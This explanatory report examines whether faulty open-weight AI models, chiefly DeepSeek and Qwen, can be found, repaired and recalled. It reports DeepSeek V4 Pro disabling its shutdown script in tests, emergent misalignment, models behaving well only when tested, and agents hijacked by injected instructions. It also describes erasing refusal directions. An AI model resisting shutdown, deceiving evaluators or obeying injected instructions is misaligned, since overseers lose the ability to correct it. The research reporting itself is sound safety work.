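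Testing an open-weight model also cannot show how fine-tuned copies of it would behave, and Concordia AI tested only V4 Pro itself. Before a release, DeepSeek could fine-tune several copies on typical data and test those too. This would cost little compared with training the original and would probably catch some common problems, but no developer can anticipate every way people will modify a model.

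### What a developer could be expected to catch

A pre-release test should catch a fault that is common, shows up in short tasks and resembles something testers already look for. V4 Pro's resistance to shutdown meets all three conditions. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy has a rule on testing without guardrails, which matters because a test with guardrails would have found the fault less than a third as often.

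GPT-4o's flattery was also common and quick to appear, but OpenAI had no test for it. Such a test is easy to add once someone thinks of it, so developers should get better at catching familiar faults. They will still miss some new ones, particularly when a model has abilities that earlier models lacked.

Outside testers can help because they choose different tests from the developer's. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its technical report. On some of them, including tests of reasoning and software engineering, the model did worse than DeepSeek's report suggests. These were tests of ability, but a developer could just as easily leave out an unflattering test of behaviour.

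Developers can find some of the faults that appear in long tasks and in derivatives if they spend more time and money on testing. They will still miss most very rare faults, some of which will surface only when millions of people use the model. A company that hosts its model faces the same limits, but it can still change the model once a fault appears.

Stricter testing could prevent many recalls, but some serious faults are still likely to be found after release, either because nobody looked for them in time or because the tests could not have found them.

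Behavioural tests are least reliable for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers would be more likely to catch such a model if they could also examine its internal activity. They could have done this with V4 Pro from 13 August, when its weights became public.

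## What public weights let outsiders find and repair

After DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights, researchers anywhere could examine the model's internal activity, retrain it and test it as often as they liked, without telling DeepSeek. The objection that openness makes faults easier to correct depends on this freedom, which matters most when the developer or its government would rather keep a fault quiet.

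How much this is worth depends on what outsiders have actually found with the weights, and on whether their repairs reached anyone.

### What researchers can do with the weights

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that people with the weights can record and change. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this access in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a separate network to break the internal activity of both models into recurring patterns, with part of the network reserved for patterns that only one model had. One of Qwen's patterns corresponded to the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one of Llama's to American exceptionalism. When the researchers turned up the Qwen pattern, the model answered a question about Tiananmen Square with something like propaganda, and when they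 turned it down, the answer became more truthful.

The researchers had expected to find political patterns, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b they also found one they had not known about, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. An ordinary test finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so a method that can find unexpected ones is valuable. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before launch. However, most of the patterns that the method assigned to a single model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, so researchers have to check each one. Bricken works for Anthropic, a competitor of Alibaba, but the study did not need Alibaba's permission because the weights were public.

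Retraining can also reveal facts that a model has learned but often omits from its answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally gave correct answers. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model produced 26 percent of the relevant facts. After the researchers retrained it on general examples of honesty, it produced 73 percent. Those examples had nothing to do with China, so the model must already have contained the facts.

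That experiment needed the weights, but some simpler methods worked nearly as well. Showing a model examples of truthful answers before questioning it made it considerably more honest. The researchers could also detect falsehoods by showing a model its own answer, presented as another model's, and asking whether it was accurate. This was almost as reliable as asking an uncensored model. Both methods should work through an ordinary API.

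Weights also let people repeat a test on exactly the same model, because a downloaded file doesn't change. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's older V3 model censored 13.4 percent of 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 tended to censor. Some of the difference was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1, but anyone with the prompts can check the result on both models. Anyone checking Concordia AI's shutdown results might need a downloaded copy of V4 Pro, since DeepSeek had planned to move its API customers to another model before the assessment came out.

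Finally, public weights let researchers test a model separately from the filters around it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted K3, which has a filter, with the official weights run without one on another company's servers. Only the hosted version had its reasoning mode switched on, so the filter may not explain all the differences. The audit appeared two weeks after Moonshot published the weights. Agarwal works for a little-known group that might have struggled to get special access from Moonshot.

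### Emergent misalignment in Qwen

Some of the most useful research on misalignment has used Qwen models as test subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, it gave misaligned answers to roughly 20 percent of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers were misogynistic, and others were about destroying humanity. The researchers did not need GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models on OpenAI's servers.

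Researchers needed weights to investigate the cause. OpenAI's staff, who have GPT-4o's, found an internal pattern that they described as a misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 at Oxford. They located it with a subtraction:

persona direction = average activity during misaligned answers − average activity during aligned answers

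The researchers then removed this direction from a model they had trained on openly harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21 to 10 percent, which suggests that the persona caused about half of them. They also added the direction to another model that shared only its early training with the first. That model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for a random direction.

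The training method also mattered. When Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter for the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on insecure code, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they retrained all the weights on the same code, only 0.3 percent were. But retraining all the weights on bad medical advice made about 22 percent of answers misaligned. These results are relevant to derivatives because many small developers use adapters, which are cheaper to train. A developer could download a well-behaved Qwen model, train an adapter on code that nobody had checked for security flaws, and get a model that misbehaves in unrelated conversations.

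They also tested ways to prevent the problem. One was to add to the training examples an instruction that openly asked for insecure code, so that the model could learn to write it without changing its general character. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 percent to zero. Another was to push the model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. But this raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 percent, and the result held in three separate training runs. A volunteer who tried to repair a model this way without testing it could make it much worse.

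The researchers had created the misalignment themselves, so the study did not find a fault in Qwen2.5 as Alibaba released it. But it showed how such faults can arise and which remedies might work, and developers of hosted models can use that knowledge too. Qwen2.5 was nearly two years old at the time, so this kind of research does not necessarily require companies to publish their newest and strongest models.

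### Two American studies of DeepSeek

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports something closer to a hidden fault in a released model. The American security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied what it told the model about the customer. Without those details, 19 percent of R1's code had serious security flaws. When the code was said to be for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent did, although the location had nothing to do with the task.

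The company tested 121 combinations of customer and place, with five attempts at each task, which produced 250 answers per combination and 30,250 per model. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a difference as large as the one for Tibet would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. With 121 combinations, one or two increases that large would not be surprising. The overall pattern is more convincing, because mentions of the Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. A smaller model distilled from R1 had similar biases, often stronger ones.

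CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that R1 learned negative associations with them during political training, and that these associations affected the code it wrote, perhaps as a form of emergent misalignment. Nobody has shown that this is the cause. If the effect was unintended, it is misalignment by the developer's own standard, unlike a refusal to discuss Tiananmen.

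CrowdStrike could have made the same comparison through DeepSeek's API, but a filter there might have caused the difference. Running the bare weights ruled this out. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, often after working out a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning. Since CrowdStrike ran the weights without an outside filter, these refusals had to come from the model itself.

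The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published a broader evaluation in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, AI agents were given malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

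According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using the companies' APIs. Presumably it did this only for the open models, since the comparison included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI could therefore have run most of these tests without DeepSeek's weights. With the weights, it did not have to send its tests to a Chinese company's servers, and DeepSeek could not block it or change the model partway through.

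Public weights also let others check CAISI's results, which is useful because CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A university in Brazil could download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public benchmarks, though not the private ones that CAISI built with its partners. The hijacking and refusal tests mostly concern attackers and misuse, so the evaluation provides less evidence about misalignment than CrowdStrike's study does.

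### Small models and large ones

Most of this white-box research used models far smaller than the strongest Chinese ones. Casademunt and colleagues limited their white-box work to models that fit on one reasonably sized graphics chip. When they moved on to DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a large Qwen3.5 model, they used only methods that do not require loading the weights. Drake and Eberstadt had up to eight high-end chips and could fully retrain models with at most 32 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many.

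Researchers could study a smaller relative of a large model instead, but they might miss problems because the two do not always behave alike. CrowdStrike found that a distilled model with 70 billion weights was often more biased than R1. Casademunt and colleagues found that the same distilled model stated falsehoods much less often than R1. Emergent misalignment can also depend on size. With the smallest adapters, 10.4 percent of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 2 percent or less for the versions with 14 and 7 billion weights.

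Publishing the weights of a very large model therefore gives many people permission to examine it, but far fewer have the means. Well-funded companies, government institutes and some universities do. These groups are still more varied than a single developer's safety team, and they do not all answer to the same government.

### Perplexity's repair of R1

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to recognise these subjects and used it to select 40,000 user prompts, leaving out any with personal information. It then prepared factual answers, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes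 that Perplexity did not disclose exactly where these answers came from, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they introduced new biases.

Perplexity tested the result with 1,000 prompts on subjects that China often censors. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, gives these approximate results:

| Model | Answers that judges rated as censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% |
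| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% |
| o3-mini | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

Both people and AI models did the judging, but Perplexity did not specify how it divided the work. R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of R1 on most general tests and about one point lower on a set of hard mathematics problems. Perplexity concluded in *R1 1776*, the description that accompanies the weights, that the retraining had not affected R1's core reasoning.

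Other researchers found two problems that these tests had missed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 refused to discuss. At full precision, the model answered questions on Chinese politics. After compression to 8 bits per weight, it again refused ten groups of topics, including Tiananmen. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was serving a compressed one to its API customers, as one of its engineers confirmed. The company had fixed its service by 8 April. Anyone who had downloaded the model and compressed it would have had to discover the problem for themselves. Most of the model formats SentinelLABS found in its scan were compressed even further.

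The second problem emerged when Microsoft made its own version of R1, *MAI-DS-R1*. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and another 110,000 meant to make the model safer. On some 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, it answered 99.3 percent, the same as R1 1776, and its answers were more relevant. It also produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776. In Microsoft's tests, R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese.

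R1 1776 shows that users can change a model in ways its developer would not. DeepSeek has to comply with Chinese censorship law, but its MIT licence allowed an American company to undo the censorship and publish the result as R1 1776. Outsiders then found faults in the repair, and a second company produced a better one. Supporters of open weights hope correction will work roughly this way.

The same freedom allows people to make a model more dangerous. Researchers can locate the internal direction behind a model's refusals and erase it. Volunteers have posted versions of Qwen3 altered this way, and Casademunt and colleagues used them in their study of censorship. Such a version may talk more freely about Xinjiang, but it may also help someone who asks for malware. An adapter that made a model less likely to accept shutdown would be just as easy to publish, and the model's developer could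 not stop anyone from using it.

### Getting the repair to users

Microsoft's repair seems to have been better than Perplexity's, but far fewer people downloaded it. In the autumn of 2025, Perplexity's R1 1776 had about 57,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Microsoft's version had 284, and none of the site's partner hosting companies offered it. These figures leave out use through each company's own services, but a 200-fold difference is hard to explain by quality. Perplexity's version came first and got more publicity. The DeepLearning.AI article had already raised the question of how many developers would choose a corrected R1 over the original.

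Even when outsiders find a problem, users may get only a warning. Microsoft tells customers, in its cloud service's description of *DeepSeek R1 0528*, that it and external researchers found R1 to be "less aligned than other models", and it recommends adding its content filter. Customers who don't add the filter still get the same model. CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after R1's release. Its immediate advice to companies was to test coding assistants thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use them, and it did not offer a corrected R1.

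Publishing a fault can also help attackers. Anyone who wants to hijack R1-based agents can practise on a private copy, with no provider watching, and then use whatever works against companies that run the same weights. A company that never updates its copy of R1 stays exposed. Disclosure is less risky when the fault causes harm without an attacker, as with the insecure code for customers in Tibet, because those customers need to know and a criminal gains relatively little.

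Outside research may help more with the next model than with existing copies. A developer can add CrowdStrike's prompts to its own tests, or screen training data for the kinds of examples that cause emergent misalignment. But newer models are not automatically safer. CAISI tested both R1-0528 and the newer V3.1, and rated R1-0528 more secure. Rager and colleagues also point out that developers could train a model to pass a published test without fixing the underlying problem. Outsiders would be more likely to notice this if they had the weights.

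This suggests that openness has helped people find faults more than fix the copies already in use. There is no well-documented case of outsiders finding serious misalignment in a Chinese open model, repairing it, and persuading most users to switch. R1 1776 comes closest, but it corrected a behaviour that DeepSeek had intended.

### Access for selected auditors

A developer could let outsiders examine a model's internal activity without publishing the weights. Auditors might work on the developer's servers, or a government institute might hold a copy under contract. The technology for remote study already exists. Rager and colleagues used NDIF, an American research platform that lets people experiment on the internal activity of large models without hosting them. NDIF serves open models, but a company could offer similar access to a closed one. It could also let auditors fine-tune the model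 on its servers, as OpenAI did for the customers who discovered emergent misalignment.

This would keep recall possible, because no uncontrolled copies would exist. The auditors could also study the full-sized model on the developer's hardware. Most independent researchers could not afford to run it themselves, even if the weights were public.

Outsiders can test a model before its weights are public, even without white-box access. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were released, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the British and American institutes' joint evaluation, which focused on what K3 could do in cyberattacks. A study of K3's internal activity would probably take longer than the 11 days between those two dates.

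The main weakness of supervised access is that somebody has to grant it. DeepSeek let Concordia AI publish its findings without a veto, so it might also allow white-box tests for resistance to shutdown, which it has commercial reasons to fix. DeepSeek seems much less likely to invite CrowdStrike, which tracks Chinese hackers, to investigate how R1 responds to prompts that mention Falun Gong. Even if the company were willing, the Chinese government could forbid it. Auditors who depend on continued access may also avoid subjects that would annoy the developer.

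For ordinary malfunctions, supervised access could therefore provide much of the value of open weights, if the auditors were competent and free to publish. It would be a poor substitute where the developer or the state wanted the behaviour or wanted to hide it. Auditors could have told DeepSeek that R1 censored its answers, but DeepSeek already knew, and only people with the weights could change the model's behaviour.

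## Whether similar models would spread anyway

If a Chinese developer lets auditors study a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, it can still recall the model. This achieves little if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model a few months later, and there is good evidence that one would. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks it first among American open models. Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, reports that Meta released its open Muse Glimmer in August and said it would publish its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. If such releases continue, Chinese companies that withhold their weights would lose their users abroad and only briefly delay the spread of models that nobody can recall.

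### Marginal risk when the model itself is faulty

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out steps for assessing marginal risk, which here means the risk open models add beyond that from closed models and older technology such as web search. An analyst identifies a threat, establishes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse. The analyst also considers how easily the defences could adapt and states the remaining uncertainties.

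Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse this way and found the analysis incomplete in six. They judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, at least in early 2024, but a lot to the risk from fake sexual images of real people.

They designed the method to assess deliberate misuse and left out scenarios in which AI systems take control. They also acknowledged that it cannot account for risks nobody has thought of yet, and faults that surface only after release are often unforeseen. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm a model will do later, partly because people will fine-tune it.

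The concept can still apply to misalignment, with a different comparison:

added risk = harm from the released model's faults − harm from the faults of whatever people would use instead

Suppose 100 companies would run a Chinese open model, and 70 of them would install a correction if it proved faulty. Without that model, 60 of the companies would run an American open model and update it at the same rate. The other 40 would use a hosted model, which the provider would correct for all of them. If each model has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, the expected number of companies left with a faulty model is 3 with the Chinese release and 1.8 without it. But if the American open model has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, the expected number without the Chinese release is 3.6, so blocking the release would leave slightly more companies with a faulty model.

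These numbers are invented, but they show why equal capability is not enough for the objection to succeed.

Some faults are probably common to the whole industry. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models all resisted shutdown in tests, so an American substitute might well do the same. Other faults seem specific to one developer. If political training caused DeepSeek-R1 to write less secure code for customers in Tibet, there is no reason to expect the same fault in Amazon's Ergo. Models from different companies in the same country can also behave differently. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated, although this measures only resistance to attackers.

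### Releases, theft, imitation and independent work

An open release from another country gives people a model with its own faults. More open releases are likely, and some will come from companies that usually sell access to their models. Lv expects SpaceXAI may release the weights of Grok 4.6, which is currently closed, after several newer versions come out, because the company has done this with earlier models.

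Theft is the only route that reproduces a model exactly, including its faults, and the original developer cannot patch the stolen copy. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 the weights spread through file-sharing networks. The size of newer models offers limited protection. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 takes up 4.9 terabytes at full precision, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 11 hours. However, a government that stole a competitor's best model would probably keep it secret, so theft is likely to create far fewer copies than publication.

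A developer can also imitate a model through distillation, without having its weights. Kotasthane and colleagues list several accusations that Chinese companies did this to American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025, Anthropic later accused three Chinese companies, and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot after it released Kimi K3. K3 has sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. That suggests imitation but does not prove it, because K3 could have learned the name from Claude conversations posted online.

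Training a model on another model's answers can copy faults as well as abilities. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers inherited some of its censorship and biases. An open Chinese model trained on a hosted American model's answers might likewise acquire a subtle fault. The American provider could then quickly correct its own model but not the imitation, so keeping weights private does not always contain a fault.

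Developing a similar model independently takes skilled engineers, a lot of chips and perhaps $200 million, but companies can catch up with far less computing than the leaders used. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

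Much of this work depends partly on models that others have published. Kotasthane and colleagues describe how Chinese companies build on each other's published models and so avoid repeating expensive work. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, competitors at home and abroad would lose some of that help. This might slow the spread of capable models more than a comparison of existing models suggests.

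### How much time Chinese restraint would buy

Raschka took the score of each leading open model on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute compared skills in cyberattacks, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

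| Date | Ability | Open model | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | General | Ergo (United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| January to May 2026 | General | Most capable open models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months | CAISI |
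| October 2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The difference between the Chinese and American open models matters most for the objection. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached its score. Ergo's weights came out 175 days after a closed model had reached Ergo's lower score. If American open models stay 175 days behind, one of them should match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Had every Chinese company held back models of that level, the world would have waited longer for open weights of that quality by about

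175 − 64 = 111 days

Comparing the two models' lags on 3 December instead gives 84 days. Based on this one pair of models, Chinese restraint would therefore delay the spread of similar models by roughly three to four months.

That estimate could easily be wrong. Raschka made the comparison only two days after Ergo's release, and the American gap had presumably looked larger in November. The estimate also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. If Chinese and American developers prepare for public tests to different degrees, their real gap could be larger or smaller than the index suggests. American companies might also publish sooner if Chinese models were no longer available, since they would have more customers to win.

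Three or four months is short, but it is enough time for some useful work. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 104 days after the weights came out. If the weights had been delayed by 111 days, people could have read about the shutdown problem a week before they could download the model. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare. For misalignment, that time helps only if someone uses it to test the models about to be released, including the American ones.

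### Who can run the largest models

The senior Z.ai engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed thought that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people can run them at a dangerous scale and the United States already has stronger ones. The claim about American models is well supported, since UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest closed models. The claim about computing power is less convincing, given the memory Qwen3.8 needs.

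Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights. If each takes up 4 bits, the total is

2.4 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.2 trillion bytes, or 1.2 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill

1,200 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 15 chips

According to Qwen, Alibaba's development team, the model uses only 95 billion weights for each token. But it may need different ones for the next token, so all of the model's weights have to be in memory for it to run quickly.

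In practice, 15 chips are not enough. *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide for the widely used model-running program vLLM, lists the 4-bit weights at about 1.45 terabytes. That is more than 4 bits per parameter would take, because the format stores extra scaling numbers and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Including working memory, the guide puts the total at 1,737 gigabytes, or 22 H100s. Cloud companies often rent these in machines of eight, so a user would need three machines.

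Renting an H100 costs between $1.49 and $6.98 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, prices updated October 2026). Twenty-four of them would cost about $36 to $168 an hour, or roughly $310,000 to $1.5 million for a year of continuous use. A student could afford to rent them for an hour, and a hospital group, a startup with investors or a successful criminal gang could afford a year.

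A company could also run more than a hundred AI agents on one such installation. In a test that vLLM describes, eight of Nvidia's newer chips handled 128 requests at once, each at about 18 tokens per second. If the model had a fault, all of those agents would have it.

Compression to 4 bits barely affects Qwen3.8's performance. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) reports 76.4 percent on a test of computer tasks, compared with 76.0 percent for the original, and similarly close results on five other tests. Heavier compression reduces accuracy. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8* offers a 397-gigabyte version that needs at least 450 gigabytes of memory. On other large models, that format gave the same most likely next token as the reference version 66 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a somewhat larger format. Compression that severe could also change how a model behaves, as compression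 did when it made Perplexity's uncensored version of R1 refuse questions again.

Smaller models weaken the engineer's argument more. Qwen3.8 also comes in a version with 27 billion weights, which Unsloth can fit into 17 to 19 gigabytes, small enough for one good gaming graphics card. It scored 61.7 percent on a software engineering test, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February 2026. On a broad test of expert knowledge, it scored 30.8 percent and Opus scored 40.0. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

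People who rent chips have benefited more from better small models than from lower prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median hourly price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The price for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and only older chips became cheaper. Newer chips do more work per hour, which offsets some of the increase.

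Many users do not need to rent chips. NVIDIA lists five outside companies that offer the full Qwen3.8 through an API and charge customers only for what they use. The engineer therefore underestimates how many people can use the largest models.

High hardware costs help with recall by pushing people towards hosts that can install a correction for all their customers at once. Alibaba's official page for the full Qwen3.8 showed 978 downloads in a month, while Unsloth's collection of compressed copies of the 27-billion-parameter version had 5.8 million. Downloads are a poor guide to total use, but these figures suggest that a correction to the largest model would have to reach far fewer copies. Copies of the smaller model are much harder to correct, but each can probably do less damage.

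### Restraint by one country or by both

If Beijing alone stopped its companies from publishing their strongest models, American open models would fill the gap after perhaps three or four months, and China would lose influence abroad in the meantime. If Washington alone stopped American companies from publishing, it would barely delay the spread of the most capable open models, because a Chinese company publishes them.

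Washington could also try to keep Chinese models out. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin. A ban might persuade American banks and hospitals to stop using a faulty Chinese model, but it would not affect copies in Brazil or Indonesia. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real problem is that American restrictions on data and training hold back domestic developers, and that a ban would not fix this. Meta has a commercial interest in looser restrictions.

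Even if both governments would prefer that neither country published its riskiest models, each has a reason to allow releases as long as the other does. A joint limit could remove that reason, but it would need several things that do not yet exist.

The two governments would have to agree on which models to hold back. A limit based on capability would be easier to write, but it would miss a less capable model with a serious fault. A limit based on misalignment would need behavioural tests that both sides trusted, and a misaligned model could pass those tests if it could detect that it was being tested.

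Both governments would also need the power to enforce the limit at home. In August, Cheung and Wang wrote that Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 American rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. The White House later introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models. The framework leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. China's draft export rules would make licences for open releases automatic, so Beijing would have to tighten the rules.

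The joint delay would end if a company elsewhere, such as France's Mistral or a developer in the Gulf, published an equally capable model. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take, but it would probably take longer than the three or four months that Beijing could gain alone.

Compliance would be easier to check than in many arms agreements, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, without inspecting data centres. But the first violation would be irreversible, and a government could claim that a deliberate release was a leak. A serious agreement would therefore need rules on protecting weights from theft, and an exception for corrected versions of models already in circulation.

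China and the United States might also reach similar policies without a treaty. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thinks Beijing may come to share the American view that some models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. Witzke was talking about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Misalignment may be easier to cooperate on, because neither government wants its ministries and companies to run a faulty model. They could start by exchanging findings on faults such as resistance to shutdown, which would reveal less about military strength than findings on cyberattacks would.

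### Delay and concentration of power

The best argument for restraint is that a company cannot withdraw a model once it is published, so if tests might reveal a serious fault within a few months, waiting keeps open the option of not publishing. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The warning is about misuse, but a hospital that is slow to install security updates will probably be slow to replace a misaligned model too.

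Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that openness also helps defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, so Delangue has an interest in openness. Still, the example shows a real drawback of restraint, since a company under attack may want a capable model that no outside provider can restrict or switch off.

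Restraint could also give a few providers too much power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone how it may behave, while people can adapt an open model to their own rules. They also warn that many services could fail together if they all relied on the same few models.

Customers of a hosted model also depend on the provider's government, which could order tighter censorship or cut off access, as Washington did with Claude Fable 5. Open models can be much cheaper, too. In AISI's tests, tasks that cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Without cheap open models, users in poorer countries might have to settle for much weaker AI.

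Open weights do not remove all concentration. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do much to reduce it among the few companies that make advanced chips and sell computing power. A business in Nairobi that runs Qwen on a rented American server still depends on the server's owner, although it can move the model elsewhere.

How much restraint would concentrate power depends largely on how long it lasted. If Moonshot had waited 90 days to publish K3.1 Pro, the model would have come out 154 days after a closed model reached its score, still a shorter gap than Ergo's. Users would have lost three months of access but could have kept running older open models. A permanent ban on publishing the strongest models would be much more serious because, as the older open models fell behind, people in most countries would increasingly depend on hosted services from the United States and China.

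## Decisions and safeguards before weights are published

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer needs their help to correct it, so the decision to publish matters more than any later repair. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page policy summary on its website explaining how it will make that decision. The document was gone by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report based on copies others had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has changed its mind about the policy or only taken down the page.

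### How DeepSeek decides

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 赵 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes models that copy themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals. A model that rewrites its own shutdown script would fit this definition, so the policy covers misalignment as well as misuse.

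In each area, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. Whether they do depends on how people will get the model, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't apply to a downloaded copy. DeepSeek therefore approves hosting and publication separately, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. DeepSeek could approve a model for its API and never publish the weights.

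Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also has to test it without guardrails. Guardrails can change the results considerably. V4 Pro, for example, disabled its shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without them and 12 percent with them.

The company then assigns the model a level in each risk area by comparing it with other developers' models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), overall benchmark rankings do not affect these levels, so a mediocre model could still reach the top level for manipulation.

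| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
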